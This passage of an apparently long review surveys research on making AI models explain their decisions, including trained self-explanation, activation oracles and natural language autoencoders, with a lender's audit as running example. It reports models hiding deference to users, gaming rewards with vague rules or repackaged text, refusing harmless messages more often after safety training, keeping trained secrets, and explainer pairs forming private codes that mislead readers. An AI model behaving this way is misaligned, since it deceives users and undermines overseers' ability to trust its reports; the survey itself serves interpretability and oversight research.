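2. A second language model, the simulator, reads the cued question with the model's reasoning and answer. It predicts the answer to the version without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning to state plainly how the cue affected the answer. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
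4. Training makes the successful reasoning more probable and the misleading reasoning less probable.

Without the rewriting step, reinforcement learning took more than ten hours to reach a score that the full method reached in two, and it did worse on new cues.

In one question, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat a donut her husband was saving, and the prompt adds that the user thinks the answer is no. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion but justified its "no" by citing moral standards. After training, it reasoned that most people would judge the act unacceptable, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and still answered "no". The reward penalizes the model for hiding its deference, but not for deferring. A reward that gives too much weight to cases where the reasoning corrects the simulator can even make the model defer more,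 because the cue changed the answer in most of those cases.

Hase and Potts score the result with

G-mean = √( recall × (1 − false-positive rate) )

where recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator identifies. Plain accuracy would be misleading here. If cues change 35% of answers, a simulator with 12% recall and a 3% false-positive rate is right about two-thirds of the time, but its G-mean is only 0.34.

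On four datasets, training raised gpt-oss-120b's G-mean by 31 to 48 points. On SNLI, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with a false-positive rate below 3%. The gains transferred to new cues and new subjects. Training a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on general exam questions raised its G-mean on medical questions from 25 to 72.

### Planted hints and ordinary questions

The same method helped much less on ordinary questions, raising the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points. For these questions, a language model wrote the counterfactuals, for example by changing "most" to "least" or asking about a gas mixture instead of a mineral one. On two of four datasets, the reasoning became more useful, adding 2.4 and 3.0 points to the simulator's accuracy, up from 1.5. On the other two, the model's answers became easier to predict even without the reasoning. A fifth dataset showed no gain. Training on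 planted cues didn't transfer to ordinary questions, or vice versa.

Hase and Potts offer a convincing explanation, based on an experiment that put the cue only in the counterfactual. The model had to describe in advance how it would respond to a cue it had not seen. It learned to discuss cues but had to guess which one would appear, and a paragraph about a leaked answer key didn't help when the counterfactual cited a professor. When a question contains a planted hint, the model can see what it has to explain, but an ordinary question could change in too many ways for any explanation to cover them all.

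Even a small change in the type of cue can make the training fail. With cues in favor of an option, the G-mean of Qwen3-235B rose from 34 to 72. With cues against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, it rose only from 53 to 57, although the model fit its training examples perfectly. A lender that trained *f* to report when a good reference had helped an applicant therefore couldn't assume that *f* would also report when a bad reference had hurt one.

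### Changing the reason or changing the behavior

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, train models to describe how they handle a whole class of inputs. In their opening example, Llama-3.1-8B's stated rule is not to respond to requests involving discriminatory stereotypes, but it complies with a request to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. Explanation training removes such a mismatch by changing the stated rule to fit the behavior, while behavior training changes the behavior to fit the rule.

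They first tested explanation training where they could compute the reward exactly. A model learned to generate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own bias, and then had to state the bias. For a stated bias *b*, the reward is the log-probability of the model's own flips:

reward = heads × log *b* + tails × log(1 − *b*)

If the model generates 70 heads and 30 tails, it gets a reward of −61.1 for stating 0.7 and −69.3 for stating 0.5. Before this training, the model could imitate many coins whose biases it couldn't state. On ten coins that the reward never covered, R², which measures how closely the stated biases match the flips, rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model trained on the true biases of the other 90 coins reached 0.62, so the reward worked about as well as training on the correct answers.

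For rules about refusing requests, the reward can't be calculated with a formula, so a jury of language models scored whether each response followed the stated rule. To test the rules, Google's Gemini wrote requests that the model should refuse according to them. The model refused 36% of these requests before training and 92% after explanation training, because the rules described its refusals better. The normalized gain in simulatability rose from −0.09 to 0.81.

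Behavior training, by contrast, cut the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench, a safety test, from 15% to 0.5%, but refusals of harmless messages rose from 1% to 10%. The normalized gain was −0.29, so the rules misled the simulator. Training both sides at once gave a normalized gain of 0.66 and a harmful success rate of 3.5%.

A model rewarded only for consistency can satisfy the reward with a vague rule. In early attempts, models often claimed to follow the principle "be safe" in every situation, which is hard to contradict but useless for predicting a refusal. Pres and colleagues countered this by prompting for specific conditions and by using jurors with conflicting ethical views, who would disagree about a vague rule. The training inputs also have to include both outcomes. Qwen3-8B complied with so many requests that there were few refusals for its rules to describe. A lender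 would face the same problem if *f* had approved almost all the applicants in its training data.

### Searching for causes in real conversations

All of these methods use edits or categories that researchers chose. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that searches for the causes of surprising behavior in real conversations. It has four steps:

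1. Sample: the model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot users, 30 times each.
2. Screen: an investigator, usually the language model Claude Opus 4.6, flags an unexpected behavior and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it in any answer.
3. Investigate: the investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behavior occurs after each edit.
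4. Verify: a separate judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained a programming function called randomNum(max, min). The call randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. The parameter names apparently caused this type of mistake, which appeared in 26 of 30 answers but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

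Karvonen and colleagues treat such explanations as unproven, because an investigator can miss a cause. They base every test on individual edits. Each test item claims that an edit changes the behavior's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out items in between. The table applies these thresholds to the experiments on Gemma's mistake.

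| Edit | Frequency of mistake | Change from 87% | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename parameters "a" and "b" | 3% | 83 points | true |
| Rename parameters "upper" and "lower" | 57% | 30 points | left out |
| Add a comment explaining the parameters | 73% | 14 points | false |
| Remove the surrounding code | 93% | 6 points | false |

The false claims are plausible because the investigator thought each edit was worth trying. The gap between the thresholds keeps sampling noise from determining labels, but it also excludes partial causes, such as the names "upper" and "lower", so the test favors behaviors with one strong cause.

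### Tools that read activations gave no help

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools that translate a model's activations into words. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and, with or without a tool, estimated the probability that a claim about it was true. The table gives the AUROC for claims about Gemma, along with results for two other predictors. AUROC is the chance that a random true claim gets a higher estimate than a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

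| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini much worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with more tool calls, and for the full set of claims, including those the researchers had filtered out for vague causes or confounded edits.

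The tools changed the predictor's answers, but the new errors offset the corrections. The tools usually described both the feature that an edit targeted and the behavior, but didn't connect the two. Among 479 claims where the edit changed the behavior, the natural-language autoencoder stated the causal link in only three (0.6%). Without a stated link, the predictor became too quick to conclude that an edit would do nothing. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behavior and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

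In one conversation, a user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and because xqc is one, they changed the predictor's answer from right to wrong.

These tools have helped researchers find hidden behaviors that others deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this training leaves concepts in the activations that appear nowhere in the prompt, so they stand out. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt, so a predictor can read it there without a tool. The test also barred tools that intervene on the model, since using them could come close to running the experiment itself.

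### Yes-or-no answers transfer better than free explanations

The claims can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model its own conversation, described an edit, and trained it to answer whether the edit would change its behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B using investigations by Opus, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B using its own investigations of itself, so the larger model cannot have merely absorbed a stronger model's knowledge.

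Both models improved on new conversations from the same source and on transcripts from PETRI, an automated system that tests models in risky scenarios. Their AUROC came within 0.03 of what Opus 4.8 achieved by reading the same conversations. This is better evidence of transfer than the work on hints, because the behaviors and their causes varied widely.

The models also got better at predicting whether removing a planted hint would change their answer, a task their training had not targeted. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model predicted a change. A perfect model would score 100 where the hint mattered and 0 where it didn't.

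| Model | User's opinion: mattered | Didn't matter | Exam hint: mattered | Didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 82 | 9 | 83 | 53 |
| Opus, reading Qwen3-8B | 67 | 12 | 75 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before | 0 | 0 | 19 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after | 11 | 0 | 45 | 1 |
| Opus, reading Qwen3.5-397B | 32 | 3 | 62 | 3 |

The smaller model no longer attributed its answer to the hint every time, but it still did so in about half of the cases where an exam hint was irrelevant. The larger model still missed 89% of the cases where a user's opinion had changed its answer. Its ranking of cases was better than its yes-or-no answers, so a lower threshold for answering yes would help, but choosing that threshold would require labeled examples from the new setting.

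Training on free explanations had mixed results. The researchers asked each model why it had given its answer and checked whether it cited the hint only when the hint had mattered. The larger model's accuracy rose from 59% to 68%, compared with 64% for Opus. The smaller model learned to cite a user's opinion about as often when it hadn't mattered (82% of cases) as when it had (84%), so the 84% alone would make the training look successful.

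On conversations held out from training, five simulators tried to predict the effects of edits with and without the model's explanation. Explanations from the untrained models did not help. Those from the trained models helped the weakest simulators but misled the strongest, because they made specific, confident claims that were often wrong. A strong simulator may give up a correct prediction because of such a claim, whereas a weak one has fewer correct predictions to give up. The lender's experts could be misled in the same way, though the study tested no human readers.

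This conflicts with *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, in which ordinary self-explanations helped simulators for every model. Karvonen and colleagues point to the difference in tasks. The earlier study mostly used tables of personal records, where an explanation has only a few features to choose from, while theirs used odd behavior in long, open-ended conversations. A loan application with a dozen fields is more like the tables, and a long exchange with an applicant is more like the conversations.

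### Does a model predict itself better than another model can?

A model that predicts its own behavior well may only have learned from the training data how it tends to behave. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, then trained both on an equal number of claims about Llama. If a model can use information about itself that the other model lacks, it should outperform the other on claims about itself, but neither model did.

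Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, had found a self-advantage with planted hints and the same two models. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their results differ. They suggest that because the behavior was more varied, both models may still have been learning its general patterns, and that an advantage might appear with more data. For now, a lender has little reason to require explanations from *f* itself, since a separate model trained on the same experiments may do as well.

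### When the model changes after the labels were recorded

Training a model to explain itself can change its behavior, as it did in the work of Doi and colleagues, so that the training labels describe only how the model behaved before. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the explanations follow the original model's behavior or the trained model's. Suppose the original model answers A to a question with a hint and B without it. The label is then that removing the hint would change the answer to B. If the trained model answers B both times, the label is out of date, and a faithful explanation would contradict it.

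They trained Qwen3-8B to minimize

loss = explanation loss + λ × KL( original answers ‖ current answers )

where the first term rewards agreement with the old labels and the second keeps the model's answers close to the original ones. Some answers changed anyway. Where the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behavior in 79% of cases for exam hints, 82% for judgments of personal disputes, and 63% for refusals. It had learned to contradict its own training labels where they were out of date. Without the second term (λ = 0), its behavior drifted much further and the explanations matched the old behavior better.

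The new behavior might simply have been easier to predict, so Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original model on the changed model's answers and explanations. The copy predicted the changed model correctly 78.5% of the time, while the changed model predicted itself correctly about 88% of the time. This looks like the self-advantage that Karvonen and colleagues did not find. But the copy's explanations tended to follow its own behavior rather than the changed model's, which would have lowered its score at predicting the changed model.

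To study the mechanism, the researchers copied activations from one prompt into another and measured how much this changed the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the trained model, 0.53 in the model trained without the second term, and 0.20 in the original model. After training, the explanation seems to reuse part of the computation behind the answer. When they repeated the test with the answer to the question without its hint, the correlation was weaker and appeared in only one direction.

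The labels can come from a different model. Llama's labels agreed with Qwen's behavior on only 53% of questions, but a Qwen model trained on them still explained itself better than it explained Llama. Its accuracy about itself was 69%, compared with 88% when it was trained on its own labels. In another experiment, the researchers kept updating the labels and made a fixed share of them wrong. Explanations followed the current model when at least 70% of the labels were right and collapsed at 60%. Wrong labels did much less damage at a lower learning rate, so this threshold isn't general.

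The training method also matters. Guo and colleagues usually updated all of the model's weights. When they used LoRA, which trains added matrices instead, a higher rank allowed larger changes to the model, and the effect appeared on hint questions only at ranks of at least 96. Doi and colleagues used rank 64, as did Karvonen and colleagues, and Hase and Potts used rank 32, so their models' explanations may not follow changes in behavior in the same way.

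Guo and colleagues also changed the model deliberately. While training it to explain the effects of hints on exam questions, they taught it answers to nonsense questions about invented sciences, without explanations. It then correctly stated the effect of removing a hint on 90.5% of those questions and on 79.8% of similar questions it had never seen. A model without the nonsense training predicted these effects no better than chance. The explanations also tracked less artificial changes, such as those caused by training on warm, empathetic replies, which tends to make models agree with users more.

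This is encouraging for a lender that updates *f*, but every experiment ran the explanation training at the same time as the training that changed the behavior, so none tested a model that learned to explain itself first and changed months later. The lender could recreate the tested conditions by mixing the old explanation examples into each update, which would take little work because the old labels can be reused. It would still have to test the explanations on new applicants, since each model in the study was trained and tested on only one type of cue, and the nonsense questions kept the format of the exam questions.

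## Explainers that read a model's internal activations

An explainer can read the activations that *f* computes while producing its answer, instead of learning from edits to the input. If *f* is a language model and an applicant's letter mentions a client who pays late, the activations at those words may encode an inference that the applicant is self-employed, even if *f*'s output never mentions it. The explainer is meant to put this information into words.

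### Putting an activation where a word would go

A language model first converts each piece of text into a vector called an embedding, then updates the vector layer by layer. The updated vectors are called activations. In Llama-3.1-8B the vector has 4,096 numbers at every layer, so an activation from the middle of the network has the right size to replace an embedding. A researcher can write a prompt that asks for the meaning of a placeholder symbol, replace the symbol's embedding with the activation, and let the model continue the text.

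Other methods keep the placeholder and add the activation to it a layer or two later:

*h′* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* ÷ ‖*v*‖

Here *h* is the placeholder's own activation, *v* is the activation to explain, and ‖ ‖ is a vector's length. If *h* has length 10 and *v* has length 250, the method shrinks *v* to length 10 before adding it, so that activations from any layer are added at a similar strength.

Models can sometimes describe an inserted activation without being trained to, but the results depend heavily on the activation's scale. Most researchers therefore train the explainer on vectors with known descriptions, such as the labelled directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. One dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 directions per layer, 32 times the number of dimensions in the activation, because models seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions.

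The autoencoder's training rewards accurate reconstruction from few directions, whether or not those directions mean anything to a person. To label a direction, a person or a language model looks at the text where it is most active and describes what the examples have in common, such as "city names" for a direction that responds to Tokyo, NYC and Paris. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a label can score well by describing something that only correlates with what the direction does, and then fail when the data change. For example, a direction labelled "irregular income" might respond to casual writing instead, if the two appeared together in the examples.

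### Learning from labels that already exist

Li and colleagues, in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained several language models to produce the label of a direction in Llama-3.1-8B's activation space, given only the direction. Explainers whose activation vectors differ in length from Llama's also learned a linear map from Llama's activations to their own. The researchers then tested the explainers on 1,550 held-out directions and on two kinds of vector absent from training: full activations from web text, which mix many directions, and differences between the activations for two versions of a sentence.

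For held-out directions, a language model judged how closely the explainer's description matched the existing label. Full activations have no labels, so Li and colleagues had a second language model read the description and predict how strongly the vector would respond to each word of various texts. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real responses. The table gives both scores out of 100.

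| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Label match, held-out directions | Correlation, held-out directions | Correlation, full activations | Correlation, differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Label of the nearest training direction | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
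| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

Qwen scores only slightly below Llama on held-out directions, with a label match of 70.3 against 76.2, but its correlation on full activations is 21.1 against Llama's 49.7. The change of metric doesn't explain the wider gap, because Qwen's correlation on held-out directions is only 4.5 points below Llama's. On full activations, Qwen even does worse than copying the label of the most similar training direction. Held-out directions come from the same dictionary as the training directions, so testing on them alone would have missed most of Qwen's weakness.

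On full activations, Llama also gains less from training, improving from 43.3 to 49.7. However, the 43.3 overstates the untrained model's performance because it is the best of five attempts at different scales.

### Does a model have better access to itself?

Li and colleagues interpret their results as evidence for the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. They found the same pattern on two other tasks. In one, they replaced an activation from the sentence "Paris is the capital of" with the corresponding activation from "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer had to predict whether and how the answer would change. Qwen3-8B predicted its own result exactly in 64.0% of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same examples about Qwen, predicted Qwen's result exactly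 in 54.1%. In the other, the explainer had to predict the effect of removing a hint from an exam question, and the figures were 83.4% for Qwen and 58.1% for Llama.

Self-explanation also needed less data. With 0.8% of the training directions, Llama reached 71% of its final label-match score, while Qwen reached 35% of its final score.

But in the table, Llama-3-8B, an earlier model from the same family, explains Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B explains itself, which fits the hypothesis badly. The 70-billion-parameter Llama also improved from 12.6 to 33.8 on full activations when the researchers first fitted its linear map to align the two models' activations. Li and colleagues suggest that similar activations make a good explainer, which seems right for these tests. A lender could then use a model closely related to *f* as the explainer. The hint result is harder to explain this way,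 because both explainers read the same text and neither had to interpret another model's activations.

Evidence from other experiments is mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which models sometimes detected a concept that researchers had injected into their activations, without being trained to do so. In another experiment it describes, models estimated their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their answers are, no better than they estimated other models'. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the small advantage of self-explanations persisted when the outside models were stronger. It also appeared in the Gemma 3 family, whose models write no separate reasoning before they answer, so the advantage there can't come from notes in that reasoning. The CHIVE study by Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage in self-prediction.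 Whatever access models have to their own workings seems too small and too dependent on the task for a lender to rely on.

### Answering questions about an activation

A label describes what a vector responds to, but an auditor usually has a more specific question, such as whether *f* has inferred that the applicant is an immigrant. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about inserted activations. They used about a million examples of three kinds:

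- questions about a hidden instruction that the original model had received, such as to talk like a pirate
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive
- requests to guess up to 20 tokens (words or word fragments) that came before or after the activations

The researchers tested the oracles on models trained to keep a secret. In one task, based on the game Taboo, a fine-tuned model gives hints about a secret word but never states it. An oracle trained only on the original model's activations identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. When the secret was an encoded instruction, the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. A much simpler method, having the model complete a sentence like "The secret is", beat the oracle on one of the three tasks.

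Training the oracles on more varied data helped them with tasks unlike those in their training. The full training mixture gave the best result in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. This is encouraging for a lender with new kinds of applicants, although the tests varied the model and the question rather than the people whose text the model read.

You can't tell from an oracle's answer which part of the activation it came from. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by reducing each activation to a short list of concepts. An encoder compares the activation with 32,768 learned concepts and keeps the 16 strongest matches. A language model, called the decoder, then receives only those concepts and the question. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't pick concepts to suit a particular answer.

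Huang and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder together on web text, cut into three consecutive stretches of 16 tokens. The model under study read the first two stretches, the encoder compressed its activations on the middle one into a short list, and the decoder learned to predict the last. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumes about its user, using 78 attributes such as marital status. They tested it on gender and age. With enough web text, the decoder was about as accurate on these new attributes as a version that reads the full activations.

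An auditor can inspect the list of concepts behind any answer. When one model refused a harmful request, it cited the user's safety. The decoder instead cited legal liability, and concepts related to liability were active. Huang and colleagues call such uses speculative. The labels can also be hard to interpret. In one case, the model took a user to be male, and the relevant concepts included the names "Jeff" and "Luis", although the user's message was about hormonal imbalances and contained neither name. An auditor would have to guess that these names stood for gender.

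### Blind spots and confidence

If the lender fine-tunes *f*, training a new oracle on the new model's activations can make the oracle worse at reporting exactly what the lender wants to know, as Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with five secret words and trained an oracle on each copy. The table gives results for the copies that readily gave hints and were trained only on the game.

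| Oracle trained on | Named the secret word | Named it or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

A simple classifier could still detect the secret word in the oracle's own activations, so the information was present but didn't reach the oracle's answers. The oracle plausibly learned to ignore the word because every training activation carried a trace of it, while the training questions were about other things. Every oracle did worse on copies that refused to discuss the secret, and the differences were smaller there. An oracle trained only on self-employed applicants might learn to ignore self-employment in the same way, though nobody seems to have tested this.

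Oracles also give wrong answers fluently, so users need to know when to doubt them. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways to estimate an oracle's confidence, with 6,000 samples for each combination of method and oracle. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal. When an auditor could list the possible answers in advance, scoring each one directly was the most accurate method and the best at separating right answers from wrong ones.

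For free-text answers, agreement among 20 sampled answers gave the best-calibrated confidence estimate, and tuning it required only five known secret words. With a larger set of known answers, the oracle's own probability worked equally well after rescaling and required one answer instead of 20. Both methods require cases with known answers, so a lender would need some from the new applicants to check whether answers given 80% confidence are still right 80% of the time.

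### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Oracles need training questions with known answers, and nobody has an answer key for most of what an activation contains. Natural language autoencoders do without one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced them at Anthropic in May 2026. The method trains two models, a verbalizer that turns an activation into text and a reconstructor that turns the text back into an activation:

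1. The verbalizer, a copy of the model under study, receives an activation *h* in place of a word and writes several alternative descriptions of it.
2. The reconstructor, another copy that stops at the layer *h* came from, reads each description and outputs a vector *ĥ*.
3. Each description earns a reward of −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², so a closer reconstruction earns more.
4. Training makes the better descriptions more probable and adjusts the reconstructor to bring *ĥ* closer to *h*.

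The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) ÷ (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.80 and the pair's error is 0.24, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.70. The published autoencoders for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

The reward doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the verbalizer produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation, which alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, they also penalize the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting style.

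The argument for treating reconstruction as a test of faithfulness is that the reconstructor receives only the description, so it could not rebuild the activation if the description lacked the activation's contents. Scores on five tests with known answers also rose as the FVE rose, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the score of the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

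The descriptions have also led to discoveries that other methods confirmed. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Russian well before anything in the message hinted at it, as if the model had inferred that the user was a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language.

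In another case, Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation made the model end the line with "mouse" or "house" in about half of the attempts.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) offer evidence in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that descriptions of a model's activations can contain information the model doesn't report. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English. For almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen was more accurate when it read the verbalizer's descriptions of its activations than when it read the text. A lender's model may likewise encode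 an applicant's native language without mentioning it.

### A description can identify an activation and still be false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions contain many false details and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. They advise reading the descriptions for themes, especially those that recur at neighboring words, and checking conclusions by other means.

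Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem lies in the test itself. A description only has to distinguish an activation from others for the reconstructor to rebuild it, and it can do that without correctly stating what the activation does. Suppose a description reads "words about late payment; the model is judging whether the applicant is reliable". If the first half is enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector, the second half could be false or missing without making the reconstruction worse.

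Editing the descriptions changed the model's behavior, so one could reply that the words must have meant something. Šekrst and Geld accept that the words identified the right region of activation space, but credit the finding about behavior to the intervention, not to the reconstruction score. They also reinterpret the result of deleting individual claims. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which seems to suggest that truth matters for reconstruction. But deleting false claims related to the text hurt more than deleting unrelated false claims, as one would expect if closeness in topic improves reconstruction. Both trends were noisy, and every claim tested was about the input text, not about what the model was doing with it.

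Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much individual claims matter. For a claim *c* in a description,

grounding(*c*) = reconstruction score − reconstruction score with *c* changed to a false alternative

where 0 is the score of a random match and 1 is perfect. If changing "two missed payments" to "six missed payments" lowers the score from 0.84 to 0.83, the grounding is 0.01, which is below even the lowest threshold that Dingeto used. Descriptions from a published autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B had an average score of 0.84, yet only about 2% of their 1,517 specific claims were grounded.

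That figure is a lower bound, because the same kind of test recovered a topic only 28% of the time even when the activation definitely contained it. Still, specific facts were also much harder to recover from the activations with simple classifiers than the general topic was, so the verbalizer may be filling in details that the activations don't contain. Reconstruction held up under paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that the score depends on the gist.

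*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether a reader could use the descriptions to tell a true account of a conversation from fluent false ones that differed from it in one or two claims. A score of 0% is chance, measured by giving the reader shuffled evidence, and 100% is a perfect ranking. A language model reading the descriptions scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. The same model reading the conversation scored 92% to 100%. Matching a description to its conversation was much easier, with scores of 58% to 74% for Qwen.

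This supports Šekrst and Geld's distinction. The problem isn't unique to autoencoders. An Activation Oracle's answers gave a score of only 19%, though Denamganaï asked it a single general question rather than one about the accounts.

An auditor can already read the conversation, so the more important test is whether an explainer reveals something the conversation doesn't settle. Denamganaï put hints in multiple-choice questions and tested whether readers of a verbalizer's descriptions could tell if the hint had caused the answer. A simple classifier could detect this from the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers recovered little from them. This is consistent with the CHIVE result that tools of this kind did not help predict the effects of edits.

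### Wording that only the pair understands

Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they could come to use words differently from human readers. For example, if the verbalizer wrote "salaried" for every self-employed applicant and "self-employed" for every salaried one, and the reconstructor switched the words back, the reconstructions would be just as good but the explanations would mislead every human reader. Denamganaï uses this kind of relabeling to prove that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth.

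Dingeto found such private codes in all five ordinary training runs on artificial stories and marketplace descriptions, where the true contents of each activation are known. In these runs, the verbalizer made false claims that the reconstruction depended on. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer, the share of these false claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their effect, so the drop wasn't simply due to a worse reconstructor.

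Evidence of private wording is weaker in real language models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled their points, and the FVE fell only slightly. Denamganaï found a private convention in Gemma's autoencoder but not in Qwen's, and both did badly at separating true accounts from false ones. Private wording is a real risk, but it isn't the main reason that current descriptions are unreliable.

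### Rewarding truth, or training the prediction model

Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims directly by having a language model judge each description against the text and adjusting the reward for claims that were verifiably true or false. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. Using the extra reward only for a short final phase made the claims substantially more accurate and did little harm, although the verbalizer became less sensitive to concepts injected into the activations.

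The verbalizer also read 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted summary of earlier positions. The combined changes improved results on most tests, but not on the one closest to explaining a decision, which is to identify whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. The judge can check claims about the text but not about why the model answered as it did. Longer training isn't a solution either, because after the first 100 of 500 rounds the descriptions got worse at revealing a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer, even though the reconstruction reward kept rising.

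Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims, and it learned to merge and repackage sentences in ways that raised the score without making more of its claims matter. The remedy that worked, called RECAP, changes the prediction model instead. During its training, simple classifiers try to read chosen facts from its activations, and the model minimizes

loss = language-modeling loss + *w* × classifier loss

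where *w* sets how much the classifiers count. This pushes the model to store those facts in a form that is easy to read. On the artificial stories, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small real language model, the share of stated words that were true rose from 6% to 44%.

The classifiers were more reliable than the descriptions. Dingeto simulated an attacker who replaces a true word in a description with whichever false word best preserves the reconstruction score. These substitutions removed 87% of the usual penalty for a false claim. A new classifier reading the RECAP model's activations still separated false claims from true ones with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 on the ordinary model.

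A lender that trains *f* itself could use RECAP to keep "self-employed" readable. But it would have to choose the facts in advance, and might leave out some that matter for later applicants. The readability also fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the classifiers keep training too. In addition, a model can store a fact without using it. In Dingeto's experiments, replacing the activations that held the chosen facts barely changed the model's behavior, so a true statement about what *f* stores may be a poor explanation of its decision.

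### Reading a fine-tuned copy of the model

Training an autoencoder takes a lot of compute. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the main phase alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. A lender that updates *f* often would want to keep using the same autoencoder after each update. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that autoencoders transfer well between versions of a model, but they did not study this carefully.

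In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied published autoencoders, unchanged, to 20 Taboo-playing copies of each of four models. The table gives the average change in FVE from the original model to its copies, and the median activation shift, which measures how far fine-tuning moved the activations. A shift of 1 equals the typical spread between activations for ordinary prompts.

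| Model | Shift, Taboo prompts | Shift, neutral prompts | FVE change, Taboo prompts | FVE change, neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.09 | +0.10 | +0.09 |
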